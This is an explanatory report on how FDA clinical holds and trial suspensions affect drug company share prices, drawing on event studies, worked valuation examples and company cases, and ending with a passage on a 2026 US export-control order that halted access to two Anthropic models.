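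Hwang (2013), in *Stock Market Returns and Clinical Trial Results of Investigational Compounds*, avoided that assumption by using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the abnormal returns by size and checks whether falls outweigh rises. The test suited a study with only eight pieces of bad news.

A significant abnormal return shows only that the price moved. *Event Studies* treats "abnormal returns measure value creation" as a separate claim that needs further assumptions. Solo's fall of 28.8% took $144 million off its $500 million value. If investors accepted the earlier estimates of a $400 million loss from failure and a $40 million loss from delay, the fall implies that they put the chance of failure at 29% rather than 25%. But the return alone cannot rule out that they kept their estimate at 25% and the price fell further because they trusted Solo's managers less or because some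 funds had to sell.

### Suspended trials

Cho and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the largest study relevant to clinical holds. They took 503,107 news items about 1,012 US-listed drug companies, published between January 2000 and October 2022 by Dow Jones Newswires, the *Wall Street Journal* and related outlets. A commercial database had sorted the items into 437 categories. The researchers kept only the earliest report of each piece of news and calculated the average abnormal return for each category.

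The 154 items in the suspended clinical trials category had an average abnormal return of −9.33% on the event date. Cho and colleagues calculated this with a model that adjusts for five factors, including the general market and the different returns of small and large companies. Because the drop was so large, the choice of baseline made little difference. The market model gave −9.23%, and a model that used only each share's own past average return gave −9.63%.

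The average for biotechnology companies alone was −14.03%. For pharmaceutical companies, suspended trials were not among the ten worst kinds of news, the mildest of which brought a reaction of −2.73%. The typical reaction to a suspended trial at these companies was therefore either smaller than that or too uncertain to make the list.

| Kind of news | Items | All companies | Biotechnology | Pharmaceutical |
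|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative trial results | 49 | −13.61% | −26.03% | −4.29% |
| Patient enrolment suspended | 40 | −9.62% | −10.00% | −8.81% |
| Clinical trial suspended | 154 | −9.33% | −14.03% | Not in the worst ten |
| Approval denied | 99 | −9.19% | −16.26% | −5.81% |

For biotechnology companies, the stock market loss from a suspended trial was about half the loss from a failed one, which is reasonable because many suspended trials resume.

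Company size explains part of the gap between the two kinds of company. Cho and colleagues tested this on the negative trial results, but not on the suspensions. Larger companies' shares fell less, with a correlation of 0.575 between size and abnormal return. When they put size and type of company into one regression, size had the stronger effect. A company one standard deviation larger than average had an abnormal return about 13 percentage points higher.

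They also looked for leaks, listing a category of bad news as a possible leak if shares fell significantly in the two days before the news and fell again when it came out. The list included denied approvals and negative trial results, which had a cumulative abnormal return of −1.2% in the two days before and −13.0% over the event date and the day after. It did not include suspended trials, which is mildly reassuring because many doctors, ethics committees and partners can know about a hold before investors do. But a two-day window would miss anyone who sold weeks earlier, and Kiromic's holds stayed out of the news for 58 days.

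### Why a suspended trial is only a proxy for a hold

Suspended trials include any trial that stops temporarily, whoever stopped it. They can include trials that a sponsor paused over side effects, as Xenon and Bristol Myers Squibb did, or because it was short of money. The data also run through 2020, when hospitals and sponsors suspended many trials because of the pandemic. Investors would not interpret any of these suspensions the way they would an FDA order.

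The category also misses some holds. The FDA stopped Kiromic's trials before they began, so there were no running trials to suspend. A partial hold that blocks new patients might appear under suspended enrolment instead, and other holds might fall under regulatory news. The 154 items average fewer than seven a year, while the FDA imposes hundreds of holds annually. It is hard to say whether −9.33% overstates or understates the fall after a hold. Suspensions due to money troubles or pandemic delays probably pull the average towards zero, but a sponsor that stops its own trial may have seen something worse than the FDA has, which would make the fall larger.

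The closest thing to a study of holds alone is *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues, 2022), which found 39 holds on cancer drugs that companies had disclosed between 2016 and 2021. Of these, 29 concerned toxicity, seven concerned manufacturing and three had other causes. The toxicity holds reduced market value by a median of 15% at small and medium-sized biotechnology companies and 0% at large companies.

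Snyder and colleagues report changes in market value rather than abnormal returns, so some of the 15% may reflect movements in the general market. They also warn that their sample is small and covers a limited range of market conditions. Still, every event in their sample is an actual FDA hold, and their result for small companies is close to the 14.03% that Cho and colleagues found for biotechnology companies with a quite different method.

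### How trial failures compare

Singh and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 study, studied 13,807 trial outcomes at 379 US-listed companies from 2000 to 2020. The outcome most similar to a clinical hold is a trial that ended early because of safety problems or side effects. The average abnormal return for these trials was −0.75% on the event date, less than a tenth the size of the figure for suspended trials.

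The difference comes mostly from which events each study counts. Cho and colleagues counted trials that had made the news. Singh and colleagues started from a commercial database, which includes many trials that investors had never heard of, run by companies with dozens of others. For trials that ended over safety, they used the day the last patient was examined as the event date, which may not be the day the company announced the end of the trial. The smaller figure better describes what usually happens to share prices when a trial ends over safety, and the larger one describes what happens once the press reports it.

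Company type mattered more than any other feature Singh and colleagues measured, including the disease and the trial phase. After they adjusted for the other features, share prices of early-stage biotechnology companies moved 8.32 percentage points more than those of big pharmaceutical companies on the event date, and 10.95 points more over two days. Even so, the trial and company features fell far short of explaining why some share prices moved more than others.

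They also found that after bad outcomes the cumulative abnormal return kept falling for about two weeks, so a one-day or two-day figure may leave out part of the loss. But a longer window also takes in more unrelated news. Over ten trading days, the ordinary noise in Solo's return would grow from 5% to about 16%.

Hwang studied 24 announcements of trial results made between January 2011 and May 2013 by seven large companies, each with annual sales of more than $5 billion. The median cumulative abnormal return, from two days before the announcement to the day itself, was −2.0% for the eight negative results and +0.8% for the 16 positive ones. Hwang found no significant difference between biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies, which fits the idea that size is the main factor, since all seven were large.

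At small companies, bad news also moved prices more than good news did. In *Inflection Point*, a white paper from the data company IQVIA, Gores, Harries and Capuzzi examined about 1,500 trials run by emerging drug companies between 2017 and 2023.

| Trial phase | Price change on a positive result | Price change on a negative result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | +3% | −7% | 2.3 |
| Phase 2 | +12% | −16% | 1.3 |
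| Phase 3 | +11% | −22% | 2.0 |

These price changes are not adjusted for market movements. Gores and colleagues compared the average closing price on the two days before the result with the average on the day of the result and the day after. If a company publishes the result after the market closes, that day's closing price predates the news, so the method measures only about half of the fall. Some of the true falls may therefore be larger than reported.

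Gores and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to expectations and partly to psychology, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Expectations alone could explain it. If investors think a phase 3 trial has a two-thirds chance of success, the share price already includes two-thirds of what success would be worth. Success then adds only the remaining third, while failure removes two-thirds, so the fall is twice the rise.

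Companies say roughly when trial results are due, so investors have time to form a view, but clinical holds are unscheduled. The share price beforehand probably includes only a small allowance for a hold, so the fall should reflect nearly the whole expected loss. Shares can rise again if the FDA lifts the hold. Fulcrum, which was developing a drug for sickle cell disease, saw its shares rise 38.5% on that news in August 2023, according to BioWorld. Averages of the initial fall don't show such recoveries, or that some companies never recover.

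The white paper also reports, relevant to holds, that negative results cut share prices by 14% when they came early because of side effects or because the drug was not working, and by 17% in other cases.

| Study | Bad news | Change in share price or value |
|---|---|---|
| Snyder and colleagues | Toxicity holds in cancer trials | Median −15% at small and medium-sized companies, 0% at large ones |
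| Cho and colleagues | Suspended trials in the news | Mean −9.33%, or −14.03% for biotechnology |
| Gores and colleagues | Early negative results at emerging companies | Average −14% |
| Hwang | Negative results at large companies | Median −2.0% |
| Singh and colleagues | Trials that ended early over safety | Mean −0.75% |

### What the averages miss

These studies cover only the holds that companies announced. Suppose the FDA put 100 trials at listed companies on hold, and the companies announced 25 of the holds, after which their shares fell by an average of 14%. If announcing the other 75 would have caused an average fall of 2%, the average for all 100 would be 5%, but a study of the announced holds would find 14%. Companies need not disclose immaterial holds, so the published averages probably overstate the effect of a typical hold. Not all undisclosed holds are minor, though, since Kiromic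 and Biopure kept serious ones from investors.

Companies also tend to announce a hold together with its cause. When a company announces that a patient has died and that the FDA has stopped the trial, an event study measures the combined reaction to both. The two reactions can be roughly separated in Sarepta's case, because its shares fell much further on the day it confirmed a third death than they did in after-hours trading once the FDA had announced the hold. But investors may already have expected a hold after three deaths, so some of the first fall may have been a reaction to that prospect.

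Hwang dealt with overlapping news by dropping any announcement that came within two days of another important event at the same company. Doing the same for holds would discard most of the serious ones. A better design would compare companies that reported similar injuries, some with an FDA hold and others with only a voluntary pause. The difference in stock reaction between the two groups would be an estimate of the effect of the FDA's order, provided that the FDA had not simply chosen the more dangerous drugs for holds.

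An average can also be far from what any company actually lost. If eight companies lose 5% each and two lose 60%, the mean fall is 16% and the median is 5%. Among the trials that Singh and colleagues studied, the worst single-day abnormal return for a safety problem was −80%, compared with an average of −0.75%. Snyder and colleagues' median is more useful here because it means that about half of the small companies lost more than 15%, so a board planning for a hold should not treat 15% as the worst case.

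### How many holds become public?

The FDA has released yearly totals of its holds in response to freedom of information requests. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) reports that the FDA's drug centre imposed 380 holds (259 full and 121 partial) in the 2022 fiscal year, the most in 12 years. The biologics centre, which handles vaccines and most gene therapies, imposed 115 in the 2022 calendar year, bringing the total to about 495.

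The *Wall Street Journal* counted more holds, an average of 664 a year from 2017 to 2021 and 747 in 2022 up to mid-December, according to an excerpt in Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to*. Both counts draw on FDA data, so they must define a hold differently. For example, one might count each trial and the other each IND.

The number of holds the public hears about is small compared with these totals. CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024) reported on a conference poster by University of Southern California student Harish Venkatesh and his mentor, Eunkoo Pacifici. They compiled 94 holds from January 2020 to January 2024, or about 24 a year. These were only the holds they could find, although CGTLive described them as all the holds in the period.

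If the FDA had imposed 495 holds in each of those four years, 94 holds would be about 5% of the total. At the newspaper's figure of 747 a year, they would be about 3%. Both percentages are rough because the yearly number was changing. According to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024), an official from the biologics centre said its holds had fallen in recent years, partly because its staff were talking to sponsors earlier.

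Many of the missing holds belong to sponsors with no shareholders to inform. The FDA's drug centre received 1,210 commercial INDs and 750 research INDs in 2025, according to its *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*. If holds were split in the same proportion, excluding research sponsors would raise the share to between 5% and 8%. Private companies account for some of the rest. Venkatesh and Pacifici named the shortage of public information as a major limitation of their work.

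Their list is also incomplete. Kweder and Hilscher (2024), in *Reducing The Number Of Clinical Holds On Cell And Gene Therapies*, estimated from public information that the FDA had put at least 136 cell and gene therapy trials on hold since January 2020. The poster's breakdown implies only about 35 such holds over almost the same period. One hold can stop several trials, which may explain part of the gap. The breakdown also contains an error, at least as CGTLive reported it, because the 27 biologics and 11 small-molecule drugs listed under clinical problems add up to 38, not the stated 48.

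Kweder and Hilscher's figure suggests that investors hear about a much larger share of cell and gene therapy holds. Pink Sheet's yearly totals imply more than 250 such holds between the start of 2020 and August 2023. If each of the 136 trials represented one hold, around half would have become public, or somewhat fewer once the later months are counted. That is plausible because many of these therapies belong to small listed companies for which almost any hold is material, but the share across all holds is certainly lower.

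### Do holds drag down the whole sector?

Venkatesh and Pacifici also claimed that the Nasdaq Biotechnology Index, which tracks drug companies listed on Nasdaq, fell significantly during months with continuously high numbers of holds. CGTLive's account doesn't include the size of the fall or how they tested it, so the claim is weak evidence that holds affect share prices across the sector.

The direct effect of a clinical hold is far too small to noticeably move an index that gives large companies most of the weight, because the shares that fall hardest on a hold belong to small companies. If the companies in such an index were worth $1 trillion in total, Solo's loss of $144 million would lower it by about 0.014%. Ten such losses in one month would lower it by 0.14%, less than the index often moves in an hour.

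Holds could still have an indirect effect if one company's hold made investors doubt a whole technology. For example, a death in one gene therapy trial can reasonably worry shareholders of every company that uses the same virus. The effect would appear first in the shares of close rivals, so an event study of those rivals on the day of the announcement would be a much more precise test than a monthly index.

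Timing is another problem. Snyder and colleagues describe 2021 and 2022 as a bear market for biotechnology, and the drug centre's holds reached their 12-year high in 2022. Holds and falling share prices would therefore be correlated in that period even if neither caused the other. The wider market also explains a good deal of the index's movement. BioWorld described one spring in which drug stocks rose roughly in line with the broader market despite a run of clinical holds.

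The 94 holds were spread over four years, an average of about two a month, so a "high" month may have had only four or five. A few bad months for shares in general would be enough to produce the pattern. To make the claim convincing, Venkatesh and Pacifici would need to subtract the general market's return from the index's return each month, as an event study does for a single share, and then check whether months with many holds still stood out.

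## Why do some holds halve a company's value and others barely move it?

A clinical hold can lower a company's value in four ways. It may delay the drug's launch, force the company to spend more on the drug, make investors think the drug is less likely to succeed, and reduce the trust that investors, partners and doctors have in the company. When a company loses a third or a half of its value, most of the fall reflects what investors infer about the drug, and delay and extra spending explain only a small part.

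### Taking a price fall apart

Mono, a third invented company, has one drug and $50 million in cash. If the drug succeeds, it will be worth $1,000 million when it goes on sale in four years' time. Investors give it a 30% chance. They also discount future money at 12% a year, which means that they value $112 next year at $100 today. Mono is therefore worth:

(0.30 × 1,000) / 1.12⁴ + 50 = 191 + 50 = $241 million

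The FDA then puts Mono's trial on hold. The table adds one consequence at a time.

| Consequence | Value of Mono | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| The drug goes on sale six months later | $230 million | 4% |
| Mono also spends an extra $20 million | $210 million | 13% |
| The chance of success also drops from 30% to 20% | $150 million | 38% |
| Investors also want 15% a year instead of 12% | $137 million | 43% |

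The last row treats reputational cost as a higher discount rate. If investors no longer fully believe Mono's managers, they will want a higher return for the risk of more bad surprises. Reputational cost can also come from a partner demanding better terms or hospitals no longer referring patients.

Of the $104 million that Mono loses, $60 million comes from the lower chance of success, $20 million from the spending, $13 million from the loss of trust and $11 million from the delay. The chance of success matters most because nearly all of Mono's value depends on the drug succeeding. If that chance dropped to 15%, the company would lose half its value even without any loss of trust. A delay alone would have to last almost nine years to halve the company's value.

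The 4% for delay is a little low because a patent keeps running during a hold, so the company may also lose some months of protected sales. If Mono expected ten years of steady sales before its patent expired and the hold used up six months of that time, the delay would cost about 6%. US law can restore part of the lost patent time. Delay also costs more when a rival is close behind.

The same hold removes a very different share of value at other companies. Each row below uses the $91 million loss from the first three steps.

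| Company | Value before the hold | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Mono | $241 million | 38% |
| Mono with $200 million in cash | $391 million | 23% |
| Mono with other drugs worth $760 million | $1,001 million | 9% |
| Legion, with fifty drugs | $100,000 million | 0.09% |

This is why Snyder and colleagues could find a median loss of 0% at large companies. But a company's other drugs protect its value only if the hold gives investors no reason to doubt those drugs. If the other drugs in the third row used the same technology as the one on hold, and investors cut their valuation of those drugs by a tenth, the company's value would fall by 17% instead of 9%.

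The drug's stage matters as well. If a hold lowers the chance of approval by ten percentage points, a drug that had a 30% chance loses a third of its value, while one that had a 90% chance loses a ninth. A drug close to approval has more value to lose in dollars, but it usually also has years of data that can outweigh one bad event.

### What investors learned in real cases

Companies whose shares collapse get most of the press coverage, so the cases below are not typical of holds. They are useful for comparing one large fall with another.

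| Company | News | Fall in the share price |
|---|---|---|
| Arrowhead, January 2015 | Partial hold on a hepatitis B trial | 28% |
| Allogene, October 2021 | Hold on its trials of donor-cell cancer therapies | 46% |
| Pharvaris, August 2022 | Hold on two US trials of its lead drug | 34%, then nearly 10% the next day |
| Foghorn, August 2022 | Partial hold on a blood cancer trial became a full one | 25% |
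| Graphite Bio, January 2023 | Voluntary pause, with no FDA hold | Almost 40% |
| Regenxbio, January 2026 | Hold on two gene therapies | 17.75% |
| Regenxbio, August 2026 | Second hold on one of them | Nearly 25% in early trading |

Arrowhead's case shows that investors can react strongly to a partial hold. Citeline's *Arrowhead plummets on FDA partial hold* reported that the company's shares fell 28% on the day it disclosed the order, which covered a trial of its drug ARC-520. Delay and spending are unlikely to explain a fall that large when some of the work can continue. At Mono, a 28% fall would mean that investors had cut their estimate of the chance of success from 30% to about 24%.

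Allogene lost more because the hold cast doubt on its whole technology. The company engineers immune cells from donors to attack cancer. Buntz (2021) reports in *Allogene Therapeutics’ stock drops 46% after FDA puts hold on AlloCAR-T trials* that the FDA acted after doctors found a chromosomal abnormality in one patient. Allogene stressed that it had treated more than 100 patients, and its chief medical officer said that the company did not yet know whether the finding was medically relevant. But if the fault lay in how Allogene made or edited its cells, it could affect every product. The FDA had also stopped the trials of all the company's drugs, so having several gave it little protection.

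Pharvaris, a Swiss company, was testing a capsule for hereditary angioedema, a rare disorder that causes attacks of severe swelling. It told investors only that the FDA's hold was based on nonclinical (laboratory or animal) data and that a formal letter would follow in about thirty days, so they had to guess at the problem. GEN reported that the drug works in a similar way to an older one, Firazyr, which has shown signs of long-term toxicity. Pharvaris's managers told an analyst that they had seen no such toxicity in their own candidates, but the shares still fell 41% in two days, from $18.49 to $10.99.

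By comparison, Biohaven's shares fell 14.73% after it disclosed a partial hold in a clearer announcement. Vagueness may have added to the fall in Pharvaris's shares, but the two holds also differed in scope.

A delay can also cost a company more when a rival is close, as in the Pharvaris case. Shares in KalVista, which was developing competing pills, rose nearly 10%, and one analyst wrote that the hold might let it retake the lead. KalVista's own drug had come through a four-month hold the year before. Some of the value Pharvaris's shareholders lost therefore seems to have gone to KalVista's shareholders, which would not have happened if the hold had only delayed Pharvaris's sales by a few months.

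Foghorn's case shows that earlier bad news only partly softens the effect of a later hold. The FDA had already put its blood cancer trial on partial hold after a patient died with signs of differentiation syndrome, a dangerous reaction in which maturing blood cells cause inflammation. More than three months later, after Foghorn submitted data on further suspected fatal cases, the FDA imposed a full hold. Investors had been warned about the side effect, but not about how many patients it might have killed, and the shares fell by another quarter. The drug kept some of its value because a separate trial in an eye cancer continued.

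### Falls without an FDA order

Graphite Bio's case suggests that the FDA's order itself does not cause most of the loss in value, because the company's shares fell sharply over a safety problem without one. The company had treated one patient with its gene-editing therapy for sickle cell disease when that patient's blood counts fell and stayed low. Graphite Bio concluded that its treatment was the likely cause, stopped the trial voluntarily and withdrew its forecast of first results by mid-2023. The shares fell from $3.06 to $1.85, according to GEN. They did not rise above $2.19 in the next three weeks.

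Graphite had treated only one patient, so investors had no good results to set against the bad one. Rivals' shares barely reacted. Editas fell slightly, while CRISPR Therapeutics and Beam rose over the same weeks. Investors apparently blamed Graphite's method, which uses a template carried by a virus to correct the faulty gene, rather than gene editing in general.

Regenxbio is a better comparison because its shares fell on safety news both with and without a hold in the same year. In May 2026 it announced that its gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy had met the main goal of a late-stage trial. The shares fell 31% that morning because two patients had suffered serious side effects and the FDA's position was uncertain (Ananthan, 2026, *Regenxbio shares sink as safety concerns overshadow muscle disorder therapy trial win*). That was about as much as they fell at the opening after the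 January hold, and more than they fell in early trading after the August hold.

Sarepta's shares also fell mostly on the news of a death rather than on the FDA's announcement. An FDA order has some further effect on the share price, but investors were already reacting to the injuries.

### Regenxbio's two holds

The January hold followed a routine brain scan that revealed a tumour in a five-year-old who had received RGX-111, a therapy for Hurler syndrome, four years earlier. Fierce Biotech's *FDA puts clinical hold on Regenxbio gene therapies weeks before approval ruling* reported that genetic material from the virus used in the treatment had inserted into the tumour's DNA, and that a gene linked to cancer was overactive there. Investigators were still examining whether the therapy had caused the tumour.

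The FDA also put RGX-121, a similar therapy for Hunter syndrome, on hold because the two shared risks. The hold on RGX-121 cost investors more, because RGX-111 was an early project that Regenxbio had already made a low priority, while RGX-121 was due for an approval decision by 8 February. The Leerink analyst Mani Foroohar, who had called approval "highly likely" the previous September, described the hold as "confusing and unexpected", according to BioPharma Dive.

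Regenxbio's hold was unexpected and came days before a decision on its drug, yet the shares fell less than in any other case in the table. Its other drugs probably explain most of the difference. Besides the Duchenne therapy, the company was developing one with AbbVie for wet macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It also had $240.9 million in cash and securities at the end of 2025, so the hold did not threaten its survival.

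The size of the fall depends on when it is measured. REGENXBIO's shares were down 32% before the market opened and about 28% at the open, at $9.60. They closed at $11.03, down 17.75%, according to RTTNews' *REGENXBIO Shares Decline 17% After FDA Imposed Clinical Holds*. A comparison with the August hold has to use early prices for both, which give falls of about 30% in January and nearly 25% in August.

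Expectations had recovered between the two holds. The FDA rejected RGX-121 after the January hold. Gardner (2026) reported in *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection* that the agency agreed in June to let Regenxbio resubmit the application. On 6 August, Regenxbio (2026) told investors that it would resubmit by the end of September. On 24 August, it disclosed the new hold and dropped that timetable.

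A scan again led to the hold. After the first hold, Regenxbio had extended its monitoring to the spine, and doctors found small nodules or cyst-like masses in five boys who had received RGX-121 three to six years before. None of the boys had symptoms. Radiologists thought the masses were probably benign, according to Global Genes' *FDA Places Clinical Hold on Regenexbio’s Experimental Hunter Syndrome Gene Therapy* (2026). Doctors don't routinely scan the spines of people with Hunter syndrome, so nobody knows how often such masses occur without the therapy. The masses could be a side effect or part of the disease, and investors had to value the drug without knowing which.

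Regenxbio had enough money to wait for an answer. In July it had received $100 million from AbbVie and about $108 million from selling shares, on top of the $105.5 million in cash and securities it held at the end of June. It expected this money to last into the fourth quarter of 2027. A company with three months' cash would have had to sell shares right after the price fell, to buyers who knew it had no choice.

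### How often holds end, and what comes back

A study of 33 holds on cell and gene therapies, announced between January 2020 and December 2022, found that the FDA had formally lifted about 80% of them by the time the study ended, after an average of 6.2 months. The most common trigger was a side effect or a death, and the FDA most often asked for a change to the trial protocol. Such a change usually costs much less than a new trial, which supports the modest figures for delay and spending in Mono's case.

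The average of 6.2 months covers only the holds that had ended. If the other seven or so eventually lasted 18 months each, the average for all 33 would be nearly nine months. The sample is also a small part of the total, since the FDA's biologics centre imposed 70 holds on cell and gene therapies in 2022 alone, according to Pink Sheet. Companies may have left many of the short ones undisclosed.

A lifted hold doesn't mean that the drug works, but some drugs have later been approved. Bluebird's sickle cell therapy Lyfgenia went through two holds before the FDA approved it (Clinical Leader, 2024). The first followed a diagnosis of myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disease that can turn into leukaemia. The second applied only to patients under 18, after one developed persistent anaemia. The anaemia was traced to a genetic condition the patient already had, and the company agreed to screen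 for it in later trials.

Share prices may recover only partly when a hold is lifted. Fulcrum lost more than half its market value when the FDA put its sickle cell drug FTX-6058 on hold in February 2023, according to The Pharma Letter's *Fulcrum soars as the FDA lifts clinical hold on FTX-6058* (2023). Carey (2023) reported in *With hold lifted, Fulcrum restarts phase Ib of FTX-6058* that the shares rose 38.5% when the FDA lifted the hold on 22 August. A 38.5% rise after a 50% fall brings a share back to only 69% of its old price.

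There were good reasons for the price not to recover fully. Fulcrum had lost six months, and the FDA's concern was partly about the type of drug, because other drugs that block the same group of proteins had been linked to blood cancers, according to Global Genes' *FDA Lifts Clinical Hold on Fulcrum’s FTX-6058 for Sickle Cell Disease* (2023). Lifting the hold let the trial resume but could not rule out that risk. At Mono, the equivalent fall and rise would take the chance of success from 30% to 15%, then back to only about 23%.

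Fulcrum's later share price provides little more information about the hold, because the company had a second drug, losmapimod, a treatment for a form of muscular dystrophy. In May 2024 Sanofi agreed to a deal on losmapimod worth up to about $1.06 billion.

Graphite did not recover. It dropped the therapy and cut half its staff, according to BioSpace's *Graphite Bio Cuts Sickle Cell Therapy, Half of Staff*, and later agreed to merge with LENZ, another drug company. Matthew Porteus, the scientist behind the therapy, launched a new company, Kamau, to develop it, and Kamau reported positive results from the first patient (GEN's *Graphite Bio*). Investors who sold in January 2023 were right to doubt the company, but the treatment may still work.

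### Do investors overreact?

A 40% fall in a company's share price can look like panic if four out of five holds end within months. Scrip, a drug industry news service, argued that investors often overreact to both good and bad news, and that the market value of a company with one drug in trials can fall below the cash it holds. It gave Graphite as an example, although it wrongly called the company's pause a clinical hold.

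Even a valuation below cash can be rational, as Scrip acknowledged. Investors who have given up on Mono's drug would value the company at $30 million if they expected its managers to spend $20 million of its $50 million in cash on a fruitless search for a replacement. Shareholders can seldom force a company to return its cash immediately.

Even if the FDA lifts 80% of holds, a hold justifies a larger fall in value than one might expect. Suppose that drugs whose holds it lifts are as promising as before and that the rest fail. Mono's chance of success then drops from 30% to 24%. With the delay and the extra spending, the company loses 28% of its value, the same as Arrowhead lost. To justify a 38% fall, investors would also have to think that a drug that gets through a hold has a 25% chance of success instead of 30%, which is a modest change after a serious injury.

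It is harder to justify a fall of half after an average hold, because the drug's chance of success once the hold is lifted would have to drop to about 19%. A fall that large makes sense when the news is worse than average, such as a hold on a company's whole technology. The holds at Allogene and Fulcrum both fit that description to some extent.

Fulcrum's recovery allows a rough estimate of how likely investors thought the FDA was to lift the hold. Suppose its shares were worth $1.00 before the FDA lifted the hold and $1.385 after. If the shares would otherwise have become worthless, the $1.00 price implies a 72% chance of lifting, which is the upper limit. If they would have kept 40 cents of value from cash and the other drug, the implied chance was 61%. Both are below 80%. Investors may have been too pessimistic, but the cancer risk gave them reason to think this hold would be harder to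 resolve than most. The calculation also ignores the possibility that the FDA would lift the hold later or on worse terms.

Foroohar thought Regenxbio's fall in January was overdone, because the company had other drugs and its main Duchenne results were due within months. The shares recovered from a 32% loss to a 17.75% loss on the same day, which suggests that the earliest sellers did overreact. But the FDA then rejected RGX-121, and the Duchenne results sent the shares down 31%. These setbacks can't show that the January price was right, but it was not an obvious bargain.

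Singh and colleagues found that shares kept drifting down for about two weeks after bad trial outcomes, and Pharvaris's shares fell for a second day. Both also suggest that investors don't generally overreact, because if they did, shares would recover on average.

No study seems to have tested this on holds. A test would track every company's shares for a year, starting the day after it announced a hold, and compare them with the shares of similar drug companies that had no hold. It could leave out undisclosed holds without biasing the result, because nobody can trade on a hold they don't know about. It would need to include companies that went bankrupt, since omitting them would bias the result towards recovery.

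When investors overreact to a hold, the low share price can also cause the loss they wrongly expected. Graphite at $1.85 would have had to sell 65% more shares than at $3.06 to raise the same money. Such a sale costs existing shareholders nothing further if the lower price is fair, but if the price is too low, they lose part of the company's value to the new buyers, even if the price later recovers. A company that can't raise money at all may abandon a drug that would have worked.

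### Measuring reputational cost

Economists can't observe trust directly, so they measure reputational cost as the part of a price fall that remains after subtracting everything else. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) is the best-known example. It covers all 585 companies that the SEC or the Justice Department pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. There was enough data to separate reputational cost from other losses for 384 of them.

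First, they added up each company's abnormal returns on the days when news of the misconduct came out, from the first sign of trouble to the final settlement. The average total was −38%. Then they subtracted two things:

- the fines and class action settlements that the company eventually paid
- the readjustment effect, which is the amount by which false accounts had inflated the share price.

They calculated the second item by multiplying the company's largest write-off of assets during the enforcement period by the usual ratio of market value to book value in its industry. If a company had overstated its assets by $10 million and shares in its industry traded at 1.5 times book value, the readjustment would be $15 million.

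Across the 384 companies, shareholders lost $152.5 billion. Legal penalties made up about 9% of this, the readjustment 24.5%, and the reputational loss the remaining 66.6%, or $101.5 billion. For each dollar of false value, shareholders lost that dollar and about $3.08 more, of which $2.71 was reputational.

This result gives managers a strong reason not to mislead investors about a hold. A company like Kiromic has to raise money from the same investors every year or two. Karpoff and colleagues found larger reputational losses at companies that depend more on implicit contracts, which are promises that courts cannot easily enforce. A promise to report bad trial news promptly is close to an implicit contract.

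The method suits concealed holds better than ordinary ones. An ordinary hold involves no deception, so the company may lose little trust. The subtraction is a larger problem, because researchers can look up a company's fines, the length of its hold and roughly what it spent, but not how far investors lowered their estimate of the drug's chance of success, which is usually the largest part of the loss.

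Mono shows how much a small error in the estimated chance of success can distort the estimated reputational cost. Its value fell by $104 million, of which $13 million was reputational cost. If a researcher estimated that the chance of success had fallen to 18% when it had really fallen to 20%, the lower chance would seem to explain $72 million of the loss instead of $60 million, and the reputational cost would shrink to about $1.5 million. An error of two percentage points in the other direction would nearly double the $13 million.

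Karpoff and colleagues faced a milder version of the same problem. They assumed that the fines and write-offs companies eventually recorded were, on average, what investors had expected when the news broke. Any error in that assumption affects the reputational share, which also deliberately includes the cost of managers' time and new controls. They argue that most of their choices make the reputational estimate too low, for instance because they attributed write-offs with other causes to the false accounts.

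The same assumption could work for a large group of holds. A researcher could follow several hundred drugs for years after their holds, compare their success rate with that of similar drugs that had no hold, and use the difference as the average drop in investors' estimates. In the cell and gene therapy sample of 33 holds, one extra approval would raise the success rate by three percentage points, more than the error that eliminated most of Mono's reputational cost.

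A rough check for a single company is to compare the fall in its shares with the value of the drug on hold. By itself, a hold can destroy no more than that value plus what the company spends to fix the problem. If a drug makes up 10% of a company's value and the shares fall by 25%, investors must also have marked down other drugs that share the same weakness or lost trust in the managers. After the August hold, Regenxbio's chief executive told investors that the spinal findings were limited to the Hunter syndrome programme. The early fall of nearly 25% means that investors either had valued that programme at close to a quarter of the company or did not entirely believe him.

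## How would a hold on a frontier AI model become public?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time, and a release hold is a government order that delays the release of one. No US agency has a standing power over AI models like the one the FDA has over drug trials. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and the company told the public the same evening. An order against a model that nobody outside the company had used would be much easier to keep quiet.

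### The order to Anthropic

On 2 June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on security assessments. Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026) reports that the order ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or give any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

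Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company by notifying it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called the letter secret and issued without warning. It added that it is legally unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and it gave no specific details of the security concern, according to the company's account in Fortune (2026). Anthropic announced it that day and shut off both models for all customers to ensure it complied. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed its existence.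 Reuters saw a copy of the letter the following Monday, and Bloomberg published it on Tuesday.

Anyone could therefore read the government's letter four days after the company received it, whereas investors in a drug company almost never get to read an FDA hold letter. Officials also spoke much more freely than the FDA's rules would allow. Fortune (2026) reported that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, whose department had already cut Anthropic off, celebrated the order in a post that weekend.

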